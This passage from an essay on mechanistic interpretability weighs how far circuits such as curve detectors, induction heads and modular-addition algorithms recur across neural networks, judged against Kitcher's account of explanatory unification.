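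These negative weights probably stop the detectors in mixed3b from responding to curves in the opposite orientation. The curve detectors one layer earlier also fire weakly for curves 180 degrees away from their preferred angle, a response that *Curve Detectors* calls an echo, but the detectors in mixed3b have no echoes.

The arrangement repeats at other angles. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, compared four of the detectors, each a quarter turn from the next. If R stands for a quarter turn, their finding is roughly that

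W_{Rj→Rk}(Rp) ≈ W_{j→k}(p).

Rotating the early detector, the later detector and the grid by the same amount leaves the weights about the same. Weights with this property are *equivariant*. The team picked these four detectors because their weights were clean and evenly spaced, and warned that real families can have gaps and irregular wiring. Still, one template with a blank for the angle describes much of the family. By Kitcher's standards, this is already a modest unification within a single network, because the behaviour of several neurons can be derived from one argument pattern.

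### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

If this account of the circuit is right, someone should be able to build a curve detector from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set all the weights of a small network by hand, using the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1 without copying its weights. They then showed both networks artificial curves with a range of radii and angles. The handmade neurons responded much as the learned ones did, although they handled colour and texture less well.

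This is good evidence that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves. The copy probably would not have worked if the team had badly misread the weights. But the copy is not a second case of a network learning the circuit, since people wrote it. It also does not show whether a different arrangement of weights would have worked as well. Researchers would need to know that before inferring another network's wiring from how its neurons respond.

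### The evidence from other networks

*Zoom In*, the article that proposed universality, showed curve detectors from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with quite different architectures. Olah and colleagues also reported finding the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet photographs. They wrote that they had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, and *Curve Detectors* repeated the claim.

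The published evidence for these matches is mainly feature visualisations, in which the neurons look alike. But the team gave no numerical measure of similarity and did not say how close a match had to be. They produced tuning curves, hand-labelled images and weight diagrams for InceptionV1 but published none for the other networks. They had planned three articles on curve detectors, covering behaviour, circuits and a comparison of models, but the comparison does not seem to have appeared.

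Curve detectors in many networks, including some trained on Places365, also respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. *Curve Detectors* suggests several possible reasons for this "combing". If it is a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit, its recurrence is indirect evidence that other networks' curve circuits are wired the same way. Biologists treat shared quirks as evidence of common descent for similar reasons. But combing may instead come from the photographs, which contain many spoked wheels and clocks with marks around the rim. If so, networks with different wiring could all show it.

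The equivariance article reports a more deliberate test. Olah and colleagues trained a new network whose architecture forced half of the neurons to come in sixteen rotated copies. Its accuracy was terrible because they had not tuned it, but it learned curve detectors, along with counterparts of several other families in InceptionV1. They counted this as a successful prediction. The result suggests that curve detection is useful enough for a rather different network to learn. It is not evidence that networks learn rotated weights by themselves, because the architecture imposed the rotation.

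The same group went further with their other example, high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) compares the weights leading into these neurons in InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, the analysis split the weights into two components with nearly opposite spatial patterns, one responding to fine detail and the other to smooth texture. The method would extract two components from any weights, so the important result is that they were the same two in every network. This is a small comparison of circuits, whereas the group's comparison of curve detectors covered only the neurons.

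### Detectors that are not single neurons

All these comparisons looked for individual neurons, a method that misses some curve detectors even in InceptionV1. The ten neurons there leave gaps in the full circle of orientations. *Curve Detectors* partly attributed the gaps to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for features that the network represents with combinations of neurons. The tool was a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a layer's activity x as

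x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i.

Each direction d_i is a particular combination of neurons, and f_i(x) is the strength of feature i. The training penalises large values of f_i(x), so only a few features are active at once. Some of the resulting features matched the known curve neurons, and others filled several of the gaps. One double-curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a remaining double-curve feature. When Gorton increased the penalty, the double-curve feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the double-curve feature was an artefact of the method.

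Gorton offered these results as early examples, not a systematic survey, and they concern only InceptionV1. They still suggest that a network with no neuron for curves at some angle may represent those curves with a combination of neurons, so matching networks neuron by neuron can understate how much they share. Allowing any combination of neurons can overstate it, because there are vastly more combinations than neurons and therefore more chances of finding a match by coincidence.

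### The argument pattern

The evidence suggests an argument pattern along these lines:

1. Network N has early detectors for lines and small curves at a range of angles. *(Checked in InceptionV1 only.)*
2. N has a unit whose weights from the early detectors are positive along an arc where the detectors fit the arc, and negative where they detect the opposite curve. *(Checked in InceptionV1 only.)*
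3. For each other angle in the family, N has a unit with the same weights, rotated. *(Checked in InceptionV1 only, and most clearly for four detectors.)*
4. The other inputs to these units seldom change their responses much. *(Checked in InceptionV1 only.)*
5. Each unit in the family fires strongly for curves at its own angle, and weakly or not at all for other shapes. *(Observed in several networks.)*

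Lines 1 to 4 are premises, and line 5 follows from them by the calculation given earlier. The filling instructions replace N with the name of an image network and allow a unit to be a neuron or, following Gorton, a combination of neurons. The pattern is fairly stringent because it specifies the signs and positions of the weights.

Some of the premises have a little support elsewhere. Researchers agree that image networks generally learn edge detectors in their first layer, which partly supports line 1. Olah and colleagues also saw some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural images, though the circuits they presented came from InceptionV1. Line 4 is uncertain even for InceptionV1, because its curve detectors have many small weights whose role the team did not understand.

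So researchers observed the pattern's conclusion in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but not its premises. They found the same fact in several networks and explained it in only one. The pattern may well apply to the others, but until someone examines their weights, its premises about them are not among the claims the field accepts, so on Kitcher's theory the derivations cannot enter the explanatory store.

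The conclusion is also about neurons in the middle of the network, whereas a circuit derivation should end with the network's behaviour. Later layers use curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. A derivation that explains why InceptionV1 classifies a picture as a clock would need several more circuits.

A training derivation would have to explain where the curve detectors come from. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves a theorem relevant to the rotating weights. If a network's overall function is equivariant, some choice of weights gives the same function and makes every layer equivariant too. The theorem assumes that the weights are identifiable, roughly meaning that the function determines them up to harmless changes such as reordering the neurons. The paper presents the theorem as an explanation of the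 symmetries that researchers keep finding in trained weights.

The theorem fits curve detectors only loosely. Most photographs are upright, and training on them does little to make a classifier treat an upside-down dog like an upright one, so the overall function probably lacks the full rotational symmetry that the theorem requires. The theorem may suit mirror images better, since dogs face left as often as they face right. In InceptionV1's middle layers, rotated copies do become less prominent and mirrored pairs more common. Even where the theorem applies, it explains only why one detector's weights are a rotated version of another's, not why the network detects curves at all.

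### Shared representations in 162 networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared far more networks but measured something different. They showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 image networks and recorded the activity in each network's penultimate layer. For each network, they calculated how similar its activity was for every pair of photographs. They then broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions, with a score for every photograph on each dimension. Animals might score high on one dimension, for instance, and red things on another.

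To compare two networks, they paired off the dimensions one to one so that the total agreement was as high as possible. The universality of dimension k in network m is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 networks:

u(m, k) = (1/161) Σ_{m′≠m} s(m, k; m′).

Here s is the squared cosine similarity between the two dimensions' scores, adjusted so that chance agreement gives about 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The averages were as follows.

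| What the researchers compared | Mean universality |
|---|---|
| Trained networks with one another | 0.196 |
| Random noise with trained networks | 0.030 |
| Image pixels with trained networks | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks with trained networks | 0.047 |
| Untrained networks with one another | 0.223 |

Trained networks therefore share much more than noise or the raw pixels would produce, but their agreement is far from complete. Repeating the breakdown on a single network gave a typical agreement of 0.84, and 0.196 is less than a quarter of that. The most universal dimension reached 0.54.

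The most surprising result, given last in the table, is that networks with random weights agree with one another at least as much as trained networks do, although they agree on different things. Architecture and the photographs can evidently produce shared structure without learning. A high universality score therefore can't show that training caused the agreement. The low score between untrained and trained networks is better evidence that it did.

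Mahner and colleagues found no single design choice that accounted for universality across the whole set. But in one comparison of networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. The researchers suspect that the visual world is the common cause. In support, they report that networks with more universal dimensions better predict the activity of neurons in a macaque's visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.74.

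None of this measures circuits, because the method starts from similarities between whole photographs and discards the weights and any information about which neurons do what. Two networks that grouped the photographs identically would score perfectly even if they did so by unrelated calculations. The method is also poorly suited to finding curve detectors, which respond to a small part of an image and sit much earlier in the network. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis at earlier layers and found higher universality there, with an average of 0.377 a tenth of the way through the network. That fits the idea that networks share their low-level features most. But the researchers calculated each layer's scores separately and tested untrained networks only at the penultimate layer, so it is unclear how much of the early agreement comes from learning.

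The study gives a reason to be wary of generalising from curve detectors. Online participants judged whether the photographs with the highest scores on a dimension shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. The most common answer was "neither" for 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, but only 4 per cent of the most universal. Yet the less universal dimensions contributed about as much to each network's similarities as the more universal ones did. If features behave like these dimensions, researchers who choose features they can understand will tend to choose ones that recur, and will overestimate how much of a network is universal.

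### Circuits shared by pairs of networks

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, comes closer to comparing circuits. It builds on *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Thasarathan and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on several vision models at once and found features common to them, from colours and textures to parts of objects. In the later paper, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues extended the idea from features to the connections between them. They trained a transcoder, a simpler substitute that learns to imitate a network's layers with features that are mostly inactive, across the layers of two large vision models together.

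For a given class of image, such as rabbits, the researchers pruned each model's circuit down to the features it needed. The pruned circuits of each pair of models typically shared a few hundred features, which alone gave 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in both models. The researchers also transferred a class from one model to the other without further training the second, which would be difficult if the resemblance were superficial.

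These tests examine what the shared features do, which similarity scores cannot measure. But the 89 to 98 per cent is relative to the full circuit in the substitute, not to the original model. Training one substitute on two models may also make their calculations look more alike than they are, because it rewards descriptions that suit both. The successful transfer reduces this worry, but comparing the weights directly, as in the study of high-low frequency detectors, avoids it.

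Thasarathan and colleagues also found, for each pair of models, hundreds of features that both models had but only one used in its circuit for the class in question. Two networks can evidently have the same feature and use it differently, so finding curve detectors in AlexNet and VGG19 does not show that the circuits around them match. Overlap between pairs also does not mean that all the models share a circuit, because model A may share one set of features with B and another with C, while all three share very little.

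## Induction heads in language models

When a story has already mentioned Mrs Dursley, a language model is likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs", even if the name never appeared in its training data. Two attention heads working together can produce this behaviour. Researchers have looked for this pair, called the induction circuit, in many more networks than they have checked for the wiring of curve detectors. They have also changed architectures and training data to find out when the circuit forms.

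### How two heads continue a sequence

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it has read A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens. To predict B, it has to find the token that came after the earlier A. An attention head selects positions by what they store, and at first the position of B stores nothing about A, so one ordinary head can't find it. The circuit uses two:

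1. A *previous-token head*, in an early layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token it finds there. The position of B now also holds a record that A came just before.
2. An *induction head*, in a later layer, compares the current token with these records. The record at B matches the second A, so the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

A head at position i attends to position j in proportion to exp(q_i · k_j). It computes the query q_i from what position i stores and the key k_j from what position j stores. After the first step, k_j contains information about token j − 1. The induction head's weights make q_i · k_j large when token j − 1 is the same as token i. This works for any tokens, so the circuit can also continue sequences that make no sense.

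Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined an induction head by its behaviour. They showed models a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head counted as an induction head if, on the second pass, it attended to the token that had come next on the first pass and raised that token's probability. The usual measure of the attention part is the *prefix-matching score*,

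S(H) = (1/s) Σ_{i=s+1}^{2s} α_H(i, i − s + 1),

where s is the length of the sequence and α_H(i, j) is the share of its attention that head H gives to position j from position i. A perfect head would score 1.

A high score does not prove that a model has the two-step circuit. Olsson and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 of another mechanism for the same behaviour, in which the first head finds the earlier A and copies its *position*, and the second head attends to the next position. Counting induction heads by score alone will include both kinds.

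### The induction circuit as an argument pattern

Written out in Kitcher's form, the circuit derivation is:

1. In network N, attention head P adds to each position a record of the token before it.
2. Attention head H, in a later layer of N, attends to positions whose record matches the current token.
3. H raises the probability of the token at the position it attends to.
4. On texts of kind I, the token whose probability H raises becomes N's prediction.
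5. In texts of kind I, the current token has occurred before, and the same token followed it each time.
6. On texts of kind I, H attends to the token that followed.
7. On texts of kind I, N predicts the token that followed.

In the classification, lines 1 to 5 are premises, line 6 follows from lines 1, 2 and 5, and line 7 follows from lines 3, 4 and 6. The filling instructions replace N with the name of a trained transformer, P and H with the names of two of its attention heads, and I with a description of a class of texts. P must come before H, but the heads can otherwise be anywhere in the network. The pattern is fairly stringent because it specifies what each head does. For example, GPT-2's position-copying heads do not fit line 1, although they lead to the same predictions.

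The blanks can be filled for two quite different models. One is a two-layer transformer that Olsson's team trained with attention heads only, without the layers of neurons in an ordinary transformer. The other is Pythia-160M, an openly available ordinary transformer with 160 million weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found apparent previous-token heads in nine separately trained versions of Pythia-160M. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the model's best induction head has a prefix-matching score of 0.978, compared with about 0.011 by chance. Removing this head damaged copying more than removing any of 24 randomly chosen heads did.

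| | Two-layer attention-only model | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| P | A previous-token head in the first layer | A head that attends mainly to the preceding token |
| H | An induction head in the second layer | The head with the highest prefix-matching score |
| I | Repeated sequences of random tokens | Repeated sequences of random tokens |
| Evidence for line 1 | Weights | Attention only |
| Evidence for line 2 | Weights and attention | Attention only |
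| Evidence for line 3 | Weights | Ablation, indirectly |
| Evidence for line 4 | Ablation | Ablation, but neurons matter too |
| Line 7 | N continues the sequence | N continues the sequence |

The derivation is much less secure for Pythia-160M. Neither study checked whether the model's induction head uses the records of a previous-token head. *Reading Without a Reader* also found that removing the neurons in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head, so the head alone may not settle the prediction. In GPT-2 models, removing the best head had little effect even though these heads also had high scores, perhaps because several heads share the work.

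Line 4 holds most easily for random tokens, because the rest of the network has little basis for predicting anything else. In ordinary text, grammar and factual knowledge may favour a different token.

Both instances use the same pattern to explain why a model continues a repeated sequence. But neither explains why the model has the circuit, because lines 1 to 3, which together state that it does, are premises in both.

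### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic also studied how the circuit forms. They analysed snapshots of 34 transformers taken during training, the largest with 13 billion weights. They trained each model only once, so they could compare sizes and architectures but not random seeds.

Their main measure was how much a model's predictions improve when it has more text to go on. The *loss* at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The measure, which later researchers call the *token-loss difference*, is

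Δ = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀,

where L_t is the average loss at the t-th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, Δ rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The jump came somewhere between 1 and 5 billion tokens into training, depending on the model, and induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models showed neither change.

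The team also looked at which predictions had changed in the opening of the first Harry Potter book. During the jump, models got better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The argument pattern fits both the mistake and the successes, since its conclusion is what the model predicts, whether or not the prediction is right.

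Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

k′_j = σ k_j + (1 − σ) k_{j−1},

where training sets σ between 0 and 1. The keys now carry information about the previous token without any previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did go through the jump, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference.

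The evidence for large models was mostly correlational. The team had no ablations for them and at most 15 snapshots of each. They suggested that models might learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would make other mechanisms possible at the same time as induction. The smeared-key result is evidence against this explanation for one-layer models, which have no earlier layer of heads to combine with, but it doesn't rule it out for large ones.

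### From training to the circuit

These findings suggest a training derivation:

1. N is a transformer with at least two layers of attention, and its makers trained it by gradient descent to predict the next token.
2. N's training texts contain many pairs of tokens that recur later in the same text.
3. On such texts, the induction circuit lowers the loss substantially.
4. When the circuit lowers the loss this much, gradient descent finds it from nearly every random start.
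5. N very probably contains the induction circuit.

Line 3 follows partly from the circuit derivation. If the circuit makes a model predict that pairs will recur, and pairs often do recur, then the circuit will improve the model's predictions. What the circuit does therefore helps explain why it forms.

Comparing one-layer, two-layer and smeared-key models tests the requirement in line 1 for two layers. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) also cites a theoretical result that supports this requirement, which is that one layer could perform the same task only if it were exponentially wider.

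They tested line 2 themselves by training 60 small models on artificial texts in which they controlled two quantities. *Frequency*, f, is the proportion of tokens that repeat an earlier token A after A has been followed by some B. *Reliability*, r, is how often B then follows again. Induction heads formed only above a boundary of roughly

r = 0.156 × f^(−0.378).

The formula requires a reliability of about 0.37 if f is 0.1, and about 0.89 if f is 0.01. Reliability matters more than frequency, which makes sense because copying from earlier text is useless if the text rarely repeats itself faithfully. But repetition alone was not enough, since by the main measure induction heads did not form when the underlying process chose each token without regard to the previous one.

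Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, left the text unchanged but removed the incentive to copy. They trained a model with a billion weights and ignored its loss on every token that completed a pair seen earlier in the same text, which excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens from the loss. They called this method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once. In a normally trained model, 12 of the 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at some point, but in the HAPAX model only one did, and there was no abrupt change.

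A control run shows that the reduction in training signal did not cause the HAPAX model's poor copying. After 5,000 steps, the normal model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7 per cent of the time, and the HAPAX model 13.3 per cent. A control model, for which the researchers ignored the same number of tokens but chose them at random, scored 93.5 per cent. This is direct evidence for line 3. It also makes line 2 more precise, since the HAPAX model was trained on just as much repetition and still learned much less copying.

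Aoyama and colleagues could also predict *when* induction heads would form. Let B be the number of texts in each training update and C the length of each text in tokens. The number of updates before the heads begin to form is approximately

U = T / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where T is a constant. Doubling B reduces the number of updates by about 23 per cent, but the model has then read about 55 per cent more tokens. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. Six of the settings gave similar times in each of three seeds.

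Few findings in interpretability are this regular, but the formula was fitted to observations, and no one has yet derived its exponents from a theory of learning. It also may not hold for other tasks. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that longer texts delay induction heads in a simplified setting. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar result from another group and suggest that longer texts contain more repetition, which helps the heads form, but also make the right earlier token harder to find. The second effect may be stronger in artificial recall tasks.

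Line 4 is the least well tested. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of how a network learns the previous-token step, but only for a single layer trained explicitly to copy the previous token. For the full circuit, researchers mostly have to count how often it appears. They have found it in many different models, but few studies vary only the random seed.

The derivation also does more to explain why models learn to copy than why they copy in this way, since GPT-2's position-copying heads would lower the loss too. Architecture partly explains the choice of method. Olsson and colleagues point out that their models do not add information about position to what each position stores, so those models could not have learned the position-copying method. In models that could use either method, something else must determine which one they learn.

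### Previous-token heads across 36 training runs

Trott's experiment varies the seed but covers only the first half of the circuit. It used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. At 16 points in training, Trott ran the models on ten English stories and measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token.

In models of all four sizes, heads that concentrated on the preceding token typically appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve based only on the logarithm of the training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores of the highest-scoring heads across all 36 networks (R² = 0.95). In larger models, the scores started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher values.

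An R² of 0.95 is weaker evidence of a precise fit than it sounds, because most of the variation is between networks that have not yet developed such heads and networks that have. Any curve that rose at about the right time would fit well. Trott also had only a few snapshots from after step 1,000. The agreement between seeds is still impressive, because the method did not force 36 networks to change at about the same time.

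The heads' positions were less regular. In the smallest model, they formed in the third layer with some seeds and in the fourth with others. Across model sizes, they tended to form in the middle layers but otherwise showed little consistency. The filling instructions for P therefore rightly leave the heads' position open. A pattern that specified a layer would be more stringent, but researchers would need several versions of it to cover even the seeds of one small model.

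The random initial weights may help determine which function each head learns. Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into the untrained version of that model. The highest prefix-matching score rose only from 0.076 to 0.122, but the heads that responded most were among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of normal training. Some heads seem to start with a slight advantage that training then amplifies.

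Trott's result supports line 4 of the training derivation only indirectly. Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions. Previous-token heads also have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word split into several tokens, so they could appear in every seed even if the induction circuit did not.

### Induction in other architectures

Some recent language models replace part or all of the standard attention mechanism. Mamba, for example, keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier position. It also has a *short convolution*, which mixes each position with the few before it.

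Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models of several kinds to recall pairs. Given A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, for example, the correct answer is 3. They corrupted the first C, which made the model fail, and then restored its original internal state at one position between its two layers. If restoring the state at the 3 brings back the right answer, the first layer must have stored the link between C and 3 there, as a previous-token head would.

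This worked for standard transformers and for an architecture called Based, in which short convolutions do the job of the previous-token head. It did not work for Mamba, which had usually finished the whole task in its first layer. In that layer, the short convolution brought the two tokens together, but in nine of the ten successful models it did so one position late, at the token after the 3. The researchers still counted this as induction, because the model first links the tokens and then retrieves the link.

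*Towards Universality* (2024) describes the same delay in a Mamba model trained on ordinary text. The paper compares this model with a transformer only qualitatively, and neither study explains the delay. But the delay appears in both studies, which suggests that it is a regular feature of Mamba rather than a quirk of one artificial task.

When Arora and colleagues removed the short convolutions, Mamba could no longer learn the task. On a harder task, in which the linked tokens need not be adjacent, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer mechanism much like a transformer's. The same architecture can therefore support more than one version of induction, depending on the task and the available components.

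Smaller changes to attention seem to leave the circuit recognisable. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a transformer that stores keys in compressed form. Its previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5 and all five of its induction heads were in layer 12, which is the expected order. This study, too, looked only at attention. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component. They copied better than ordinary models of the same size but had only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. We would expect this from the training derivation, since a model that can already copy has less to gain from learning the circuit.

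An argument pattern that covered Mamba would have to replace "attention head" with "component" and allow the record to appear one position late. It would yield more conclusions than the transformer pattern but be less stringent.

### Learning new tasks from examples

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, besides repeating sequences, might produce most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use what it has read without any change to its weights. They considered the evidence strong for small attention-only models and weaker for large models.

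In-context learning can mean that predictions improve over the course of a text, which the token-loss difference measures. Most researchers instead use the term for *few-shot learning*, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples. Şahin and colleagues divide few-shot tasks by whether the answer is already in the text. Given "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", a model should answer "pen", which it can copy. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo", which is not in the text. The argument pattern can never have "Cairo" as its conclusion, because H can only raise the probability of a token that it attends to.

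The broader hypothesis therefore needs a looser kind of induction, in which a head finds something *similar* to the current token and promotes something *similar* to what followed it. Olsson and colleagues found promising examples in their largest model. One head met the strict definition on random tokens and also helped translate between English, French and German. In a made-up task where the label depended on whether a line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, another head directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These were a few selected heads, and the team could not work out their mechanisms from the weights.

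Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the hypothesis against a rival based on *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of a task, such as naming a country's capital. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrated a task. They then inserted this average into prompts where the example answers had been shuffled, and checked whether the model became more likely to give the right answer. In 7 of the 12 models they studied, the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads did not overlap with the top 2 per cent of induction heads. But heads' function-vector and induction scores were correlated, so removing heads of one kind could easily remove some of the other kind's contribution.

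To separate them, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, and vice versa, then measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it severely. The token-loss difference showed the opposite pattern in all but the smallest models. This explains much of the disagreement with Olsson's team, who had measured only the token-loss difference in their ablations.

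The test may have left the models some ability to copy, because most of the function-vector heads that the researchers spared had higher induction scores than 90 per cent of the other heads. Still, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in three more models. One gained layers during training and another used some layers repeatedly, and both relied more on induction heads than the third, which had an ordinary design.

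Yin and Steinhardt argue that their results challenge strong versions of universality, because the two kinds of head were about equally important for few-shot learning in their smallest model but not in larger ones. However, the results challenge a claim about what the circuit is for, not the claim that it recurs, since induction scores were similar at every model size. Lines 1 to 3 of the argument pattern may well hold for all 12 models, but line 4 fails for most few-shot tasks in the larger ones.

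Induction heads could have a more modest role as a stage in development. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the other direction. They speculated that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn.

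The HAPAX experiment counts against a strong form of this idea. On 34 tasks where the model must produce the answer itself, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5 per cent and the normal model 20.6 per cent. Some of the tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded such cases, the HAPAX model scored 22.1 per cent and the normal model 15.1. The HAPAX model also developed function-vector heads, and its few-shot ability emerged at about the same time as the normal model's. This kind of learning evidently does not require the abrupt appearance of induction heads. But accuracy was low in both models, the main comparison used one seed, and some prefix matching survived, so a weak or partial induction mechanism might still help.

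Induction heads matter when the correct prediction depends on what followed the current token earlier in the sequence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in three Qwen2.5 models, which had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences as they read. Removing the induction heads reduced the two smaller models to chance and made the largest perform much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

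There is also evidence for circuits that resemble induction but copy something more abstract than a token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of whole words and contribute to translation. When the researchers removed the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased passages that they would otherwise have copied word for word. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in models that learn from examples to add one to every sum. Several heads each supply part of the "+1" operation, and these heads differ from the function-vector heads.

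These circuits extend the range of behaviour that something like induction can explain, but each needs its own premises about what the heads match and copy. A single argument pattern could cover them all if it did not specify the kind of similarity, but it would then have very little stringency.

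## Networks trained on modular addition and group multiplication

A looser version of the induction circuit covers more models, but researchers can derive less from it about each one. The same trade-off applies to explanations of small networks trained on arithmetic, where it is easier to measure because researchers can test every possible input and mathematicians already understand the tasks completely. Even so, research teams have disagreed about what these networks do, in one case about networks with the same design and training task.

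### Addition by rotation

In modular addition, the count starts again from zero at some number p, as the hours do on a clock. Modulo 12, 10 + 3 = 1, because a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network had memorised these pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it took about 10,000 passes to learn to answer the pairs it had not seen. (Freeborn's example of a unified network was of this kind.)

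Nanda and colleagues found from the weights that the trained network adds by rotation. With 12 in place of 113, the algorithm works like this:

1. *Turn each input into an angle.* A twelfth of a circle is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°.
2. *Add the angles.* The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.
3. *Read off the answer.* Each candidate answer c has its own angle, and its score is the cosine of the gap between that angle and the total. For c = 1 the gap is zero and the score is 1, the highest possible. For c = 2 the gap is 30° and the score is 0.87.

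The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself. It computes the cosine of the sum using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the sine using a similar identity.

In this example the right answer wins by only 0.13, so a little noise could change the result. The network avoids this by doing the calculation at several frequencies at once. At frequency 5, each unit is worth 150° instead of 30°. Now 10 becomes 60°, 3 becomes 90°, and the total is 150°, which is again the angle for 1. But the angle for 2 is now 300°, so its score is −0.87. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for c = 2 and at most 1 for anything else. In general, the score is

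Q(c) = Σ_f α_f cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p),

where f runs over the network's frequencies and α_f is the strength of each. If the strengths are positive and p is prime, every cosine reaches its maximum at the right answer and nowhere else, so the right answer has to win.

This formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, using five frequencies. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing all other frequencies reduced it by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which left the accuracy unchanged.

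They then trained four more networks from different seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies, and no two of the five networks shared more than one frequency.

### A second algorithm for the same task

Rotation requires the network to multiply, because the identity for cos(x + y) contains products. Attention can compute these products, because an attention weight that depends on one input multiplies information from the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens without input-dependent attention. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at the same value for every position.

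The networks with fixed attention still placed the numbers on circles, but averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example with 12 hours, the points for 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint is at an angle of 15° from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the angle for 1. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices. Zhong and colleagues therefore called this algorithm the *pizza*, and they called the earlier one the *clock*.

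For a single frequency, the two formulas differ by one factor:

Q_clock(c) = cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p)

Q_pizza(c) = |cos(πf(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πf(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the pizza algorithm gives the right answer with about a quarter of the clock's margin. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is 59, but some nearly are. One pizza network scored 33 per cent with a single circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

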